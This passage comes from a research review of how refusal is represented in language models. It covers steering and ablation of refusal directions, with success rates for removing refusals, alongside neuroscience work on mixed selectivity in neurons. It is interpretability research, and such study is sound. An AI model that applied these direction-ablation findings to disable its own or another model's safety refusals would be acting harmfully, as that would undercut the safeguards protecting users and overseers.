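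Joad and colleagues then had a language model classify the reasons the models gave for refusing, using 25 harmful prompts per direction. In Gemma, the reason closely followed the direction. Adding the direction from unsupported requests made every refusal cite the model's limited abilities. The reason followed the direction less closely in Llama and Qwen, where adding the direction from requests that treat the model as a person often led to safety refusals (48 per cent in Llama and 64 per cent in Qwen).

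In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova measured this change of wording in more detail. They studied the two directions with a cosine of 0.252, one for refusing harmful requests and one for declining questions about Gemma 2 9B itself, such as what its system prompt is. They asked ten questions about the model that it normally declined or deflected with phrases like "as a large language model", and added the difference in means between harmful and ordinary prompts to the model's activations.

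| Strength added | Harm-related phrases per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 |
| Random direction, all strengths | 1.13 to 2.16 |

The model still refused more than 80 per cent of the questions, but its stated reason was now that revealing its instructions could be harmful. A smaller Gemma model showed the same shift. Part of the rise in harm-related phrases comes from more frequent stock refusals, because the list of such phrases includes "I cannot provide".

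The reverse experiment, adding the self-reference direction to harmful prompts, raised the rate of phrases about being a language model from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova call this effect an order of magnitude smaller and infer that only the harm direction carries much information about wording. But this rise is about a third of the other (2.5 versus 7.8), and the two experiments counted different lists of phrases, so the asymmetry is not well established.

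These directions may change how the model represents the request, which is a simpler explanation than that they control the style of the refusal. A model that represents a question about its system prompt as harmful will mention harm when it declines, and one that represents a clear question as incomplete will ask for more context. This explanation fits the evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal. It also fits Son and colleagues' finding that, in a matched pair of prompts, adding the part of each direction specific to one kind of refusal shifted the stated reason towards missing knowledge or towards safety.

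To separate topic from reason, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts used to estimate a direction, keeping the subject but changing the kind of refusal they invited. They then re-estimated the direction and added it to Gemma's activations on 50 harmful prompts. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised refusals citing inability from 6 to 26. Of the other five rewrites, three raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two had no effect.

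They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing and not the topic, but only one of the six changes was large, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. The experiment also compares steering with the new directions only to the unsteered model, so it shows how the new directions change the model's wording, but not how they differ from the directions estimated before the rewriting. Steering with each original direction on the same 50 prompts would have allowed that comparison.

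### A shared core of features and a long tail

Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions have similar effects. At each of three layers in Gemma, they ranked the 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each of the 11 sets. Between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists at each layer. They call these features a shared core, and those on only one or a few lists a long tail.

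A core that large may be an artefact of the length of the lists. Khindkar and Povarova report that only about 91 features are active at a time in a Gemma autoencoder of this size. Joad and colleagues read every prompt at the same template token, where the active features probably overlap a good deal, so each set of prompts may have far fewer than 1,000 features that activate more often when the prompts are refused. Features with a difference of zero would then fill the rest of the list. If the ranking broke those ties in the same order each time, the same features would appear at the bottom of every list.

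Better evidence comes from a test that used only the top ten features from each set. In Gemma, adding their average direction raised refusal rates to 71–100 per cent on harmful prompts and 65–100 per cent on harmless ones, much as the original directions did. Random sets of ten features had far weaker effects. This supports some common influence on refusal, but not a core of nearly 900 features.

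The tail seems to reflect differences in subject matter more than different ways of refusing. Machine-written labels for the features specific to one set include transcribing audio, drawing landscapes and portraits, and giving stock-picking advice. The labels for the shared features also mostly describe requests, such as requests for disinformation. The labels also depend on the prompts given to the labelling model. For example, the same feature was labelled as requests with missing input in one collection, requests for malware in another, and requests to translate attached media in a third.

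Son and colleagues found a comparable division by projecting final-layer directions onto the model's vocabulary. The part common to safety and knowledge refusals favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure", and the difference between them separated words like "illegal" and "privacy" from words like "presently". This difference became sharp only in the last layers. The researchers propose that a model first selects refusal and then specifies the reason. The order in which the signals become readable is only indirect evidence for that sequence, because the model could encode the reason earlier in a form that this direction doesn't capture.

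### Does ablating one kind of refusal leave the others intact?

Ablation gives more evidence of separate components than steering does. Joad and colleagues ablated a single safety direction and measured refusals on sets of 47 prompts that Gemma had originally refused.

| Set | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
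| Core safety | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| CoCoNot safety | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Treats the model as a person | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Unsupported | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Indeterminate | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

After a safety direction was ablated, refusal rates on most non-safety sets stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Incomplete requests in Llama and Qwen were exceptions, and CoCoNot's safety set in Llama was an exception in the opposite direction. Only Gemma's figures measure a fall in refusals, because the experimenters did not select prompts based on whether Llama and Qwen refused them. In Gemma, the ablation stopped more than half of the refusals even where safety was not at issue. This is hard to reconcile with fully separate mechanisms because so many refusals stopped, and with a single direction because some survived.

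When Wang and colleagues told models to decline everything, ablating a safety direction also left most of the refusals in place. Topic probably doesn't explain this, because ablation still reduced refusals of harmful requests when the models were told to decline only those. As with Llama 2's system prompt, the models may have been following an instruction to refuse through a mechanism that mostly bypasses the safety direction.

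Khindkar and Povarova suppressed the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most associated with each category and report selective effects both ways. This intervention differs from ablating a direction.

| Features suppressed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harm-related | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference | 95% | 35% |

These refusal rates come from a classifier that counts phrases. The change in the answers about the model was smaller when scored by a language-model judge. Outright refusals fell from 65 to 40 per cent, but evasive replies made up most of the difference, and the model did not clearly disclose more.

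The experiment also used only ten prompts per category to find the directions and features. With so few points in 3,584 dimensions, any linear classifier can separate the categories perfectly, as Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge. The categories also differ completely in subject, so some features might simply recognize questions about the model. Suppressing those features could stop the model from refusing such questions even if every refusal went through one later mechanism. In the last of the three layers tested, suppressing the harm-related features did affect answers to questions about the model, which would fit a shared late mechanism. Khindkar and Povarova instead favour two separate circuits, because the effects of suppressing the two feature sets vary differently with depth.

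An informal forum post, *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, appears to describe the same project, but more cautiously than the paper. It acknowledges that geometrically distinct components may not be causally distinct, and that categories of harm are poorly defined. It also says the weaker of the two directions mostly reflects vocabulary, whereas the paper says it mostly detects the category.

### Why do directions from single sets transfer poorly?

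Joad and colleagues ablated each of the 11 directions and counted how many refusals stopped in a pool of fresh prompts from all the sets. Ablating a single direction usually stopped very few, which seems to favour many mechanisms. But ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of sets stopped most of them. They interpret this as a sign of a shared core that no single set captures.

In the main table, the mixed-source direction has success rates of 87.1 per cent in Qwen, 69.5 in Llama and 81.1 in Gemma. The results are less clear-cut in the appendix, which compares several ways of choosing prompts.

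| Prompts behind the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sets, median of 11 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Best single set | 91.8 | 39.8 | 14.1 |
| Core safety set (WildGuardMix) | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Another selection from WildGuardMix | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Equal mixture of sets, mean of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Mixture filtered for clear-cut cases, mean of five samples | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
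| Same filtered mixture, best sample | 63.4 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The main table's figures for Llama and Gemma match the best of five samples of the filtered mixture. Its figure for Qwen matches that of a direction from WildGuardMix alone, not a mixture. A plain mixture averages 35.0, 37.9 and 45.8 per cent. That is still better than a typical single set, but the results vary a lot between samples, from 16.8 to 63.8 per cent in Qwen.

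Estimating a single refusal direction from narrow sets of prompts could explain much of this. Suppose refusal depends only on the direction r, and a set of prompts about one topic gives the estimate (r + 2t)/√5, where t is the direction for that topic. Adding this estimate raises the activation along r by 45 per cent of the amount added, so it steers the model on prompts about any topic. Ablating it removes the whole component along r from a prompt about the same topic, with activation r + 2t, but only 20 per cent of that component from a prompt about an unrelated topic. Every direction estimated this way would then steer the model, but few would stop refusals outside their own set, even though the model had only one refusal mechanism.

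However, this account and the one with many mechanisms both predict that each direction should stop refusals within its own set, which makes up about an eleventh of the pool. That prediction fails in Gemma. The directions from professional advice and from incomplete requests stopped no refusals anywhere in the pool, and the one from requests that treat the model as a person stopped about one in 227. Llama's figures can't test the prediction, because its pool apparently contained prompts that another model had refused. Llama seems to have answered at least a fifth of them without any ablation, which is about the same share as it answered when the direction from most single sets was ablated.

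The two selections from WildGuardMix suggest that something other than the variety of refusals matters. Both consist of 32 refused and 32 answered prompts from one benchmark, yet in Gemma the direction from one stopped 1.8 per cent of refusals and the direction from the other stopped 75.8 per cent. The mixtures also reused the harmless prompts from the successful selection, whereas the single-set directions appear to have used others. The advantage of mixing may therefore come partly from those harmless prompts. Combining each single set of refused prompts with the same harmless prompts would show how much of the advantage they explain.

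In Qwen, the best direction from a single prompt set came from XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts have similar wording. According to the appendix, it stopped 97 per cent of safety refusals and 81 per cent of the others, although the main table gives an overall figure of 73.5 rather than 91.8. One narrow but well-matched set was enough to find a direction that works for nearly every kind of refusal. This is evidence for a single axis that most of the other sets estimate badly. In Gemma, the XSTest direction did almost nothing. The best mixed-source direction stopped 97 per cent of safety refusals but only 41 per cent of refusals of requests that are incomplete, indeterminate or unsupported, or that treat the model as a person.

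## What has neuroscience found about neurons that respond to mixtures of variables?

The idea that refusal might be a population code comes from research on the brain, particularly the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that primates need for planning and following rules. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) reports that about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons respond when monkeys learn a demanding task. If each neuron had only one function, a monkey would run out of prefrontal neurons after two or three such tasks. Many of these neurons instead respond to several variables. Neuroscientists disagree about how the neurons combine those variables and what the combinations are good for.

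### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, classify a neuron by how its firing rate depends on a chosen set of variables. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one of them, and a neuron with mixed selectivity responds to two or more that vary independently. The mixing is linear if the firing rate is a weighted sum of the variables, and nonlinear if it isn't.

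Suppose that a monkey sees one of two pictures and then looks left or right, and that one neuron fires at these average rates, in spikes per second:

| | Looks left | Looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 2 | 4 |
| Picture B | 6 | 12 |

The four rates average 6. Picture B raises the rate by 3 and picture A lowers it by 3, while looking right raises it by 2 and looking left lowers it by 2. If these effects just added, the four rates would be 1, 5, 7 and 11. Each actual rate differs from the corresponding sum by 1, and statisticians call this difference the interaction. If the interaction is larger than chance variation would produce, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity.

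Whether a neuron has mixed or pure selectivity depends on which variables the researchers choose. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It has mixed selectivity if the variables are the two forms of praise, but pure selectivity if the variable is the total amount of praise.

### What a nonlinear neuron adds

Mice learn which foods are safe by smelling them on other mice. In an example from Tye and colleagues, a mouse smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath, then finds one of the two fruits, and should eat it only if the smells match. Let a be 1 if the breath smelled of strawberry and 0 if it smelled of banana, and let b describe the fruit in the same way. The mouse should leave the fruit alone when exactly one of a and b is 1. Logicians call this rule exclusive or (XOR).

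In the simplest model, a downstream neuron is a linear readout, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. No linear readout of a and b can compute their XOR. If the weights are w1 and w2 and the threshold is θ, the readout must fire when only one input is 1, so w1 and w2 must each exceed θ, and their sum must exceed 2θ. It must stay silent when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. That makes 2θ at least as large as θ, so w1 + w2 must exceed θ. But the readout must also stay silent when both inputs are 1, which is impossible if w1 + w2 exceeds θ.

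More neurons with pure or linear mixed selectivity would not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of a and b. But a single nonlinear neuron that responds to the product ab is enough:

| a | b | Linear neuron: a + b | Nonlinear neuron: ab | Readout: (a + b) − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

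Each condition is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. If every neuron has pure or linear mixed selectivity, the four points lie in a plane, however many neurons there are. Adding the neuron ab lifts one point out of the plane, so the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. There are 16 possible rules for which of the four conditions should make a readout fire. A linear readout can implement 14 of them from the flat arrangement and all 16 from the tetrahedron. Without neurons like ab, the share of rules it can implement falls quickly as variables are added, to 104 of 256 for three binary variables and 1,882 of 65,536 for four.

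The dimensionality of a population's activity is the number of axes needed to locate all its points. Fusi and colleagues calculate the upper limits for two variables with k values each, counting one extra dimension for the distance from the origin. Nonlinear mixing allows up to k² dimensions, one per condition, while pure selectivity allows only 2k − 1. With four values per variable, the limits are 16 and 7. Reaching the higher limit also requires neurons that mix the variables in different ways, since a thousand copies of the same nonlinear neuron would add only one dimension.

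### Maximal dimensionality in the monkey prefrontal cortex

The main experiment that Fusi and colleagues review comes from Rigotti and colleagues (2013). Two monkeys had to remember sequences of two different objects, drawn from a set of four. In some blocks of trials they had to recognize the sequence, and in others they had to recall it by looking at the objects in order. This made 24 conditions (4 first objects × 3 second objects × 2 tasks). The data came from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

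Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality by counting how many ways of dividing the 24 conditions into two groups a linear classifier could learn and reproduce on new trials. Counting axes directly would have given too high an estimate, because noise pushes points off any plane they would otherwise lie in. There are 2²⁴ possible divisions, about 16.8 million, and the base-2 logarithm of the number the classifier can reproduce is an estimate of dimensionality. While the monkeys remembered both objects, the estimate reached the maximum of 24. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise gave fewer than 8 dimensions, consistent with the theoretical limit of 8 for pure selectivity in this task (three for each object, one for the task and one for the distance from the origin).

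The researchers needed more neurons than they had recorded to reach 24 dimensions. They created extra ones by relabelling the objects in the recorded responses, for example by treating a neuron's response to object A as a response to object B. They checked that this did not create artificial dimensions, but the estimate still assumes that unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones.

They also tested whether the population carries information that is missing from single neurons' average responses. They added noise to each neuron's responses that equalized its average across the recognition and recall tasks but kept the differences between individual conditions. A decoder could still tell from the whole population which task the monkey was doing, and its accuracy rose as the monkey had more objects to remember.

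After this change, one downstream neuron acting as a linear readout could classify at most 23 of the 24 conditions correctly by task. Its average output depends only on the neurons' average responses, so it is the same for both tasks. If all 12 recall conditions were above the readout's threshold, at least one recognition condition would have to be above it too. A decoder that first identified the condition and then looked up its task would not have this limit. The result shows that information about the task survives in combinations of variables, but the brain might need more than one step to use it.

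On trials where the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, dimensionality fell well below its maximum. A classifier trained on correct trials could identify both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten the objects. The difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials disappeared when Rigotti and colleagues subtracted the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but not when they subtracted the linear part.

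This suggests that the monkeys needed the nonlinear mixtures to respond correctly, but the evidence is correlational. A lapse of attention could both disrupt the mixtures and cause the mistake. Fusi and colleagues also cite a drug experiment in which a moderate dose of amphetamine made the high-dimensional parts of prefrontal activity more distinct and a higher dose made them less distinct. Dimensionality can therefore be altered, but amphetamine has too many other effects for the experiment to isolate what dimensionality contributes to behaviour.

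### How common is nonlinear mixing?

Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found far less nonlinear mixed selectivity. Their monkeys remembered the location of a white square for three seconds and then saw a second square. The monkeys had to keep looking at the centre of the screen if the locations matched, and look at the second square if they didn't. The researchers tested whether each neuron's response to location depended on whether the square was the first or the second. This interaction was significant in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7 per cent) and 29 of 654 posterior parietal neurons (4.4 per cent).

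Even these figures may overstate the amount of nonlinear mixing. The test used a significance level of 0.05, so about 5 per cent of neurons should pass by chance. The parietal figure is no higher than that, and the prefrontal figure is only slightly higher.

Dang and colleagues also found no drop in nonlinear mixing on error trials. In the prefrontal cortex, the average F ratio for the interaction, a measure of its size relative to noise, was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. An F ratio of about 1 is expected when there is no interaction, so there was almost no nonlinear mixing on correct trials that could have dropped on error trials. Dang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that they had relatively few error trials.

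Their test also left out the mixture that matters most for the monkeys' decision, the combination of the first and second squares' locations. A monkey has to compare the two locations to respond correctly, but the analysis excluded trials in which they differed. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which monkeys judged whether two successive stimuli matched, and prefrontal neurons showed more nonlinear mixing than parietal ones. Dang and colleagues point out that Zhou's study measured nonlinear mixing differently and did not report how many single neurons showed it. The prefrontal cortex seems to mix variables nonlinearly more than the parietal cortex does, but the proportion of neurons that do so is uncertain and probably depends on the task.

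### Codes that carry over to new conditions

High dimensionality makes it harder to learn from few examples. Fusi and colleagues illustrate this with two noisy neurons, one driven by sounds in the left ear and the other by sounds in the right. A readout needs only the difference between their firing rates to determine which side is louder. A readout trained on both rates from six sample sounds may fit chance patterns in the sample and misclassify new sounds. Reducing each sound to the difference in rates before training leaves fewer chance patterns to fit.

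Dimensionality also affects whether something learned in one situation applies in another. Bernardi and colleagues (2020) used two measures of this. Cross-condition generalisation is how accurately a classifier trained to read a variable in some conditions can read it in others. The parallelism score is the average cosine between the directions in which the variable shifts the population's activity under different conditions. A score of 1 means that the variable always shifts activity in the same direction. If the conditions can be paired in several ways, the score uses the pairing with the highest average.

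An example with three neurons shows how these measures relate to the XOR rule. The neurons' responses are a, b and m·ab, where m sets the strength of the nonlinear neuron. Changing a from 0 to 1 shifts the activity by (1, 0, 0) when b is 0 and by (1, 0, m) when b is 1. The cosine between these shifts is 1/√(1 + m²). In the table, the XOR gap is the greatest distance by which a linear readout can separate the two groups of conditions. A larger gap tolerates more noise.

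| Strength m | Parallelism score for a | XOR gap | Does a classifier for a, trained where b = 1, work where b = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | None | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | No |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.67 | No |

With m = 2, for instance, a classifier trained where b is 1 gives the nonlinear neuron twice the weight of the first neuron. The two training conditions score 0 and 5, so the threshold is 2.5. Where b is 0, the nonlinear neuron is silent and the scores are 0 and 1, so the classifier labels a as 0 in both conditions. With m = 0.5, the threshold is low enough for the classifier to work where b is 0 as well. A weak nonlinear neuron can therefore support both the XOR rule and generalisation, although the XOR readout is then more sensitive to noise.

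Bernardi and colleagues found such a combination in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus of monkeys. Activity there represented several variables in a form that generalised across conditions, yet linear classifiers could still read many other distinctions from it.

Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, studied a decision that has to generalise. Two monkeys saw two displays of 1, 3 or 9 dots and judged whether the numbers were the same. The colour of a square shown afterwards indicated whether to signal "same" by releasing a bar or by holding on to it, so the monkeys had to decide before they could plan a movement.

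The researchers recorded 691 prefrontal neurons. During the delay before the coloured square, a linear classifier could decode the decision almost perfectly, but not the coming movement. They then trained classifiers on trials with only two of the three numbers and tested them on trials that included the third. Accuracy was well above chance whichever number they left out. Information about the numbers themselves did not transfer this way, since a classifier trained on the first number could not decode the second.

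Of the 117 neurons that distinguished "same" from "different", 68 (58 per cent) responded to none of the other variables tested, so Viswanathan and colleagues classify them as purely selective. But these neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity if the two numbers are treated as the variables, because "same" is an XOR-like function of the numbers and no weighted sum of them can produce it. A population can therefore compute a nonlinear combination and then represent the result as a single variable along one direction.

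### Learning a rule can lower dimensionality

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) followed this process from the first day of training. Two monkeys saw a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (square or diamond). A reward followed blue squares and green diamonds but not the other two combinations, so predicting it required combining colour and shape (an XOR rule). The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. They increasingly looked away too soon on trials that would bring no reward, which showed that they were learning.

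The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons and divided the sessions into four stages. In the first stage, a linear classifier could decode colour, shape and their XOR from the neurons' activity. By the last stage, it decoded colour and shape less accurately, but the XOR as well as before. The width of the shapes, which never affected the reward, also became harder to decode.

Wójcik and colleagues measured the change with shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of linear classifiers over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. Colour, shape and width make eight conditions, which allow 35 such splits, and the average fell with learning. The neurons' preferences resembled random mixtures at first, but later most of their selectivity was for the XOR of colour and shape. This combination is nonlinear, but the neurons all respond to it in much the same way, so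 they add few dimensions.

In this experiment, the XOR combination also predicted the reward, so the late signal might have reflected expected reward. A second experiment avoided this problem by adding two new colours, pink and khaki, that followed the same rules as blue and green, and by analysing the period when only the colour had appeared and the monkeys could not yet predict the reward. Classifiers could identify the rule a colour signalled equally well at every stage of learning, but a classifier trained on one pair of colours became better at identifying the rule from the other pair. Neurons' preferences for the two rules were unrelated across the pairs at first (a correlation of −0.15, not significant) and moderately similar by the end (0.37), which suggests that learning aligned the two codes without adding information about the rule.

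The evidence comes from two monkeys, and because each session sampled new neurons, it describes changes in the population rather than in individual cells. It also seems to conflict with the maximal dimensionality that Rigotti and colleagues found in well-trained monkeys. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain this. Their monkeys practised a single rule for about five weeks, whereas monkeys in some other studies learned a task in parts or switched between tasks. Rigotti and colleagues' monkeys alternated between recognition and recall, which might have favoured a more flexible code. This explanation is plausible, but Wójcik and colleagues did not test it by varying the training.

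### Recovering separate variables from mixed neurons

Researchers often use principal component analysis to find the directions along which a neural population's activity varies most. The method doesn't separate variation by its cause, so one component may depend on both a stimulus and a decision. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, by Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, introduces a version that separates the variables.

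The method first splits each neuron's activity into averages, much as the picture example above split four firing rates. One part depends only on the time within the trial, and the others depend on the stimulus, the decision and their interaction. Call the full activity X and each of these parts X_φ. For each part, the method finds a decoder D_φ, which reads a few components from the full activity, and an encoder F_φ, which rebuilds the part from those components. It chooses them to minimize the total error:

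Σ ‖X_φ − F_φ D_φ X‖²

The decoder receives the full activity but must reconstruct only one variable's contribution, so it has to cancel everything else. The decoding and encoding directions can therefore differ, just as the best directions for reading and changing refusal differed in the earlier two-unit network.

Kobak and colleagues applied the method to four sets of recordings, two from the monkey prefrontal cortex (832 and 956 neurons) and two from the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region just above the eyes (437 and 214 neurons). In the first set, monkeys compared the frequencies of two vibrations on a fingertip. Many single neurons responded to both the vibration and the decision, but each component the method found depended almost entirely on one variable. Together, the components explained nearly as much of the activity as ordinary principal components.

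Most directions for different variables were nearly perpendicular, although the method doesn't force them to be. This is weak evidence that the brain actively keeps variables apart, because random directions across hundreds of neurons are nearly perpendicular anyway. The exceptions are more informative. Of 277 pairs of directions for different variables, 38 (14 per cent) were significantly far from perpendicular, which means that neurons carrying one variable tended to carry the other too.

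The results also depend on the variables that researchers supply. The rats smelled an odour that indicated whether water was available on the left or the right, then chose a side. The analysis found a strong interaction between odour and choice, but this interaction was the reward, which the rats received when their choice matched the odour. In the second monkey experiment, the apparent interaction was likewise the location of the second stimulus. An apparent nonlinear mixture may therefore be one simple variable that the researchers did not list.

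### Do neurons fall into categories?

If each neuron mixes variables at random, neurons should form a continuous spread of mixtures rather than distinct types. Raposo and colleagues (2014), as summarized by Vaccari and colleagues, reported this pattern in the posterior parietal cortex of rats. The rats judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both, and answered by choosing one of two ports. Neurons rarely responded only to the choice or only to the type of stimulus, but a linear classifier could easily read both from the population. Kobak and colleagues also looked for groups of neurons that favoured the same components, and their clustering method found a single cluster in every data set.

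Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about the rat orbitofrontal cortex, the region recorded in two of Kobak and colleagues' data sets. Their clustering analysis found distinct groups of neurons whose activity each matched a particular decision variable, such as the rat's confidence in its choice. Neurons that project to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, mostly encoded one variable related to value.

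The two results may differ because the tasks did. Hirokawa and colleagues' rats had to weigh the value of the rewards as well as the odour, so groups of neurons that respond differently to value could show up. An experiment that holds value constant could not separate them. Kobak and colleagues' samples of 214 and 437 rat neurons may also have been too small to reveal several overlapping groups.

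An intermediate pattern appeared in the parietal cortex of a paralysed person who imagined or attempted hand and shoulder movements on either side of the body. Vaccari and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, information about the side of the body was randomly mixed with information about whether the person imagined or attempted the movement.

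Vaccari and colleagues warn that a neuron may look purely selective only because an experiment varied too little. The same concern applies to the neurons that Viswanathan and colleagues found to respond only to the decision. Still, whether neurons fall into categories matters in practice, because silencing a distinct group that handles one variable removes that variable and little else, whereas silencing any group of neurons that mix variables at random disturbs many variables, as silencing one unit did in the earlier two-unit network.

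### Flexibility and generalisation

A brain can't mix every variable with every other. Twenty binary variables form 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, and reaching maximal dimensionality would take at least that many neurons. Tye and colleagues point out that this is rarely necessary. If ten of the variables matter for one task and the other ten for another, the brain can mix each set separately, and 2,048 neurons would be enough. They suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals such as neuromodulators, along with the wiring between neurons, control which variables are mixed at a given moment.

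Besides adding flexibility, nonlinear mixing can lead to far fewer decoding errors when neurons are noisy, according to work by Johnston and colleagues cited by Vaccari and colleagues. The drawback, according to Tye and colleagues, is that a population that represents every situation in full detail can't exploit what different situations have in common. However, Bernardi and colleagues' results suggest that this trade-off isn't absolute, since the same population can generalise on some variables and keep many other distinctions readable.

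The best balance depends on what the population is for. High dimensionality is valuable when the population must support tasks that are unknown in advance, because learning a new task then requires only a new readout. For one stable task, a few dimensions are enough and generalise more easily, which fits the change that Wójcik and colleagues observed as their monkeys learned.

Tye and colleagues apply the same reasoning to artificial neural networks. A network trained on a task like XOR must contain some units that mix its inputs nonlinearly, but it may contain only the mixtures that the task requires. Finding nonlinear units in a trained network therefore doesn't show that its code is high-dimensional.

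## Does refusal in language models resemble a mixed-selectivity code?

Neuroscientists record neurons, whereas most studies of refusal analyse directions in the residual stream. The residual stream's coordinates have no special status, so comparing the number of mixed coordinates in a model with the number of mixed neurons in a monkey makes little sense. Rotating the coordinates preserves angles and distances, so researchers can still compare parallelism scores, cross-condition generalisation and participation ratios between models and brains.

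In practice, the coordinates are not quite interchangeable. In an online post, Caples notes that their scales vary widely, although theories of the transformer predict that they should not. Researchers at Anthropic suspect that this variation comes from the training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately.

Transformers do contain units that resemble neurons more closely, and researchers call them neurons. They are the thousands of hidden units in each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes one token at a time. Each MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to weighted sums of the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by the resulting number, and adds the product back to the stream. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, rotating these units would change what the model computes. It is therefore meaningful to ask how many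 of them respond to both refusal and topic.

### Superposition, polysemanticity and mixed selectivity

Superposition is a property of feature directions, while polysemanticity and mixed selectivity are properties of single units. Shi and colleagues define features as in superposition if their directions overlap but one decoder from a specified class can still recover each of them to a specified accuracy. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated features. It has mixed selectivity if it responds to more than one of the variables an experimenter has chosen, whether or not those variables are related.

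The table shows how these properties can come apart in small networks. The features a, b and c are unrelated and rarely present.

| What the units respond to | Superposition | Polysemantic units | Mixed selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a; b | No | No | None |
| a + b; a − b | No | Yes | Linear |
| a + c; b + c | Yes | Yes | Linear |
| a; b; ab | No | No, if "a and b together" counts as one feature | Nonlinear |

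Two directions can overlap only if at least one unit contributes to both, so superposition always produces some units with mixed selectivity. The second row shows that mixed selectivity can also occur without superposition. In the standard model of superposition, an activation is a sum of feature directions, so the mixing is linear. However, the advantages that neuroscientists attribute to mixed selectivity, such as letting a simple readout compute XOR, require nonlinear mixing. Overlap between refusal and other features is therefore not evidence that refusal has a high-dimensional code like the one Rigotti and colleagues found in the prefrontal cortex.

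The readability of an overlapping feature also depends on the decoder. Suppose one unit stores two features as h = f1 − f2, where both features are nonnegative and usually zero. A decoder that outputs h when h is positive and zero otherwise recovers f1 whenever f2 is absent, so it makes fewer errors as the features become rarer. Shi and colleagues report that in this case every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they might recover information about refusal that a linear classifier reads poorly.

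### How mixed are individual neurons?

In 2024, Wei and colleagues and, separately, Chen and colleagues traced safety behaviour to small subsets of a model's weights or neurons. These results do not show whether the neurons have mixed selectivity, because a small subset can strongly affect refusal and still do many other things.

For years, most researchers regarded MLP neurons as too polysemantic to interpret. A 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, has since changed his mind. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

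Cammarata thinks many neurons that look polysemantic began with one function and gained related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single function.

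A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single computational role or one dominant role, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Written descriptions of the neurons were 95 per cent accurate in distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text.

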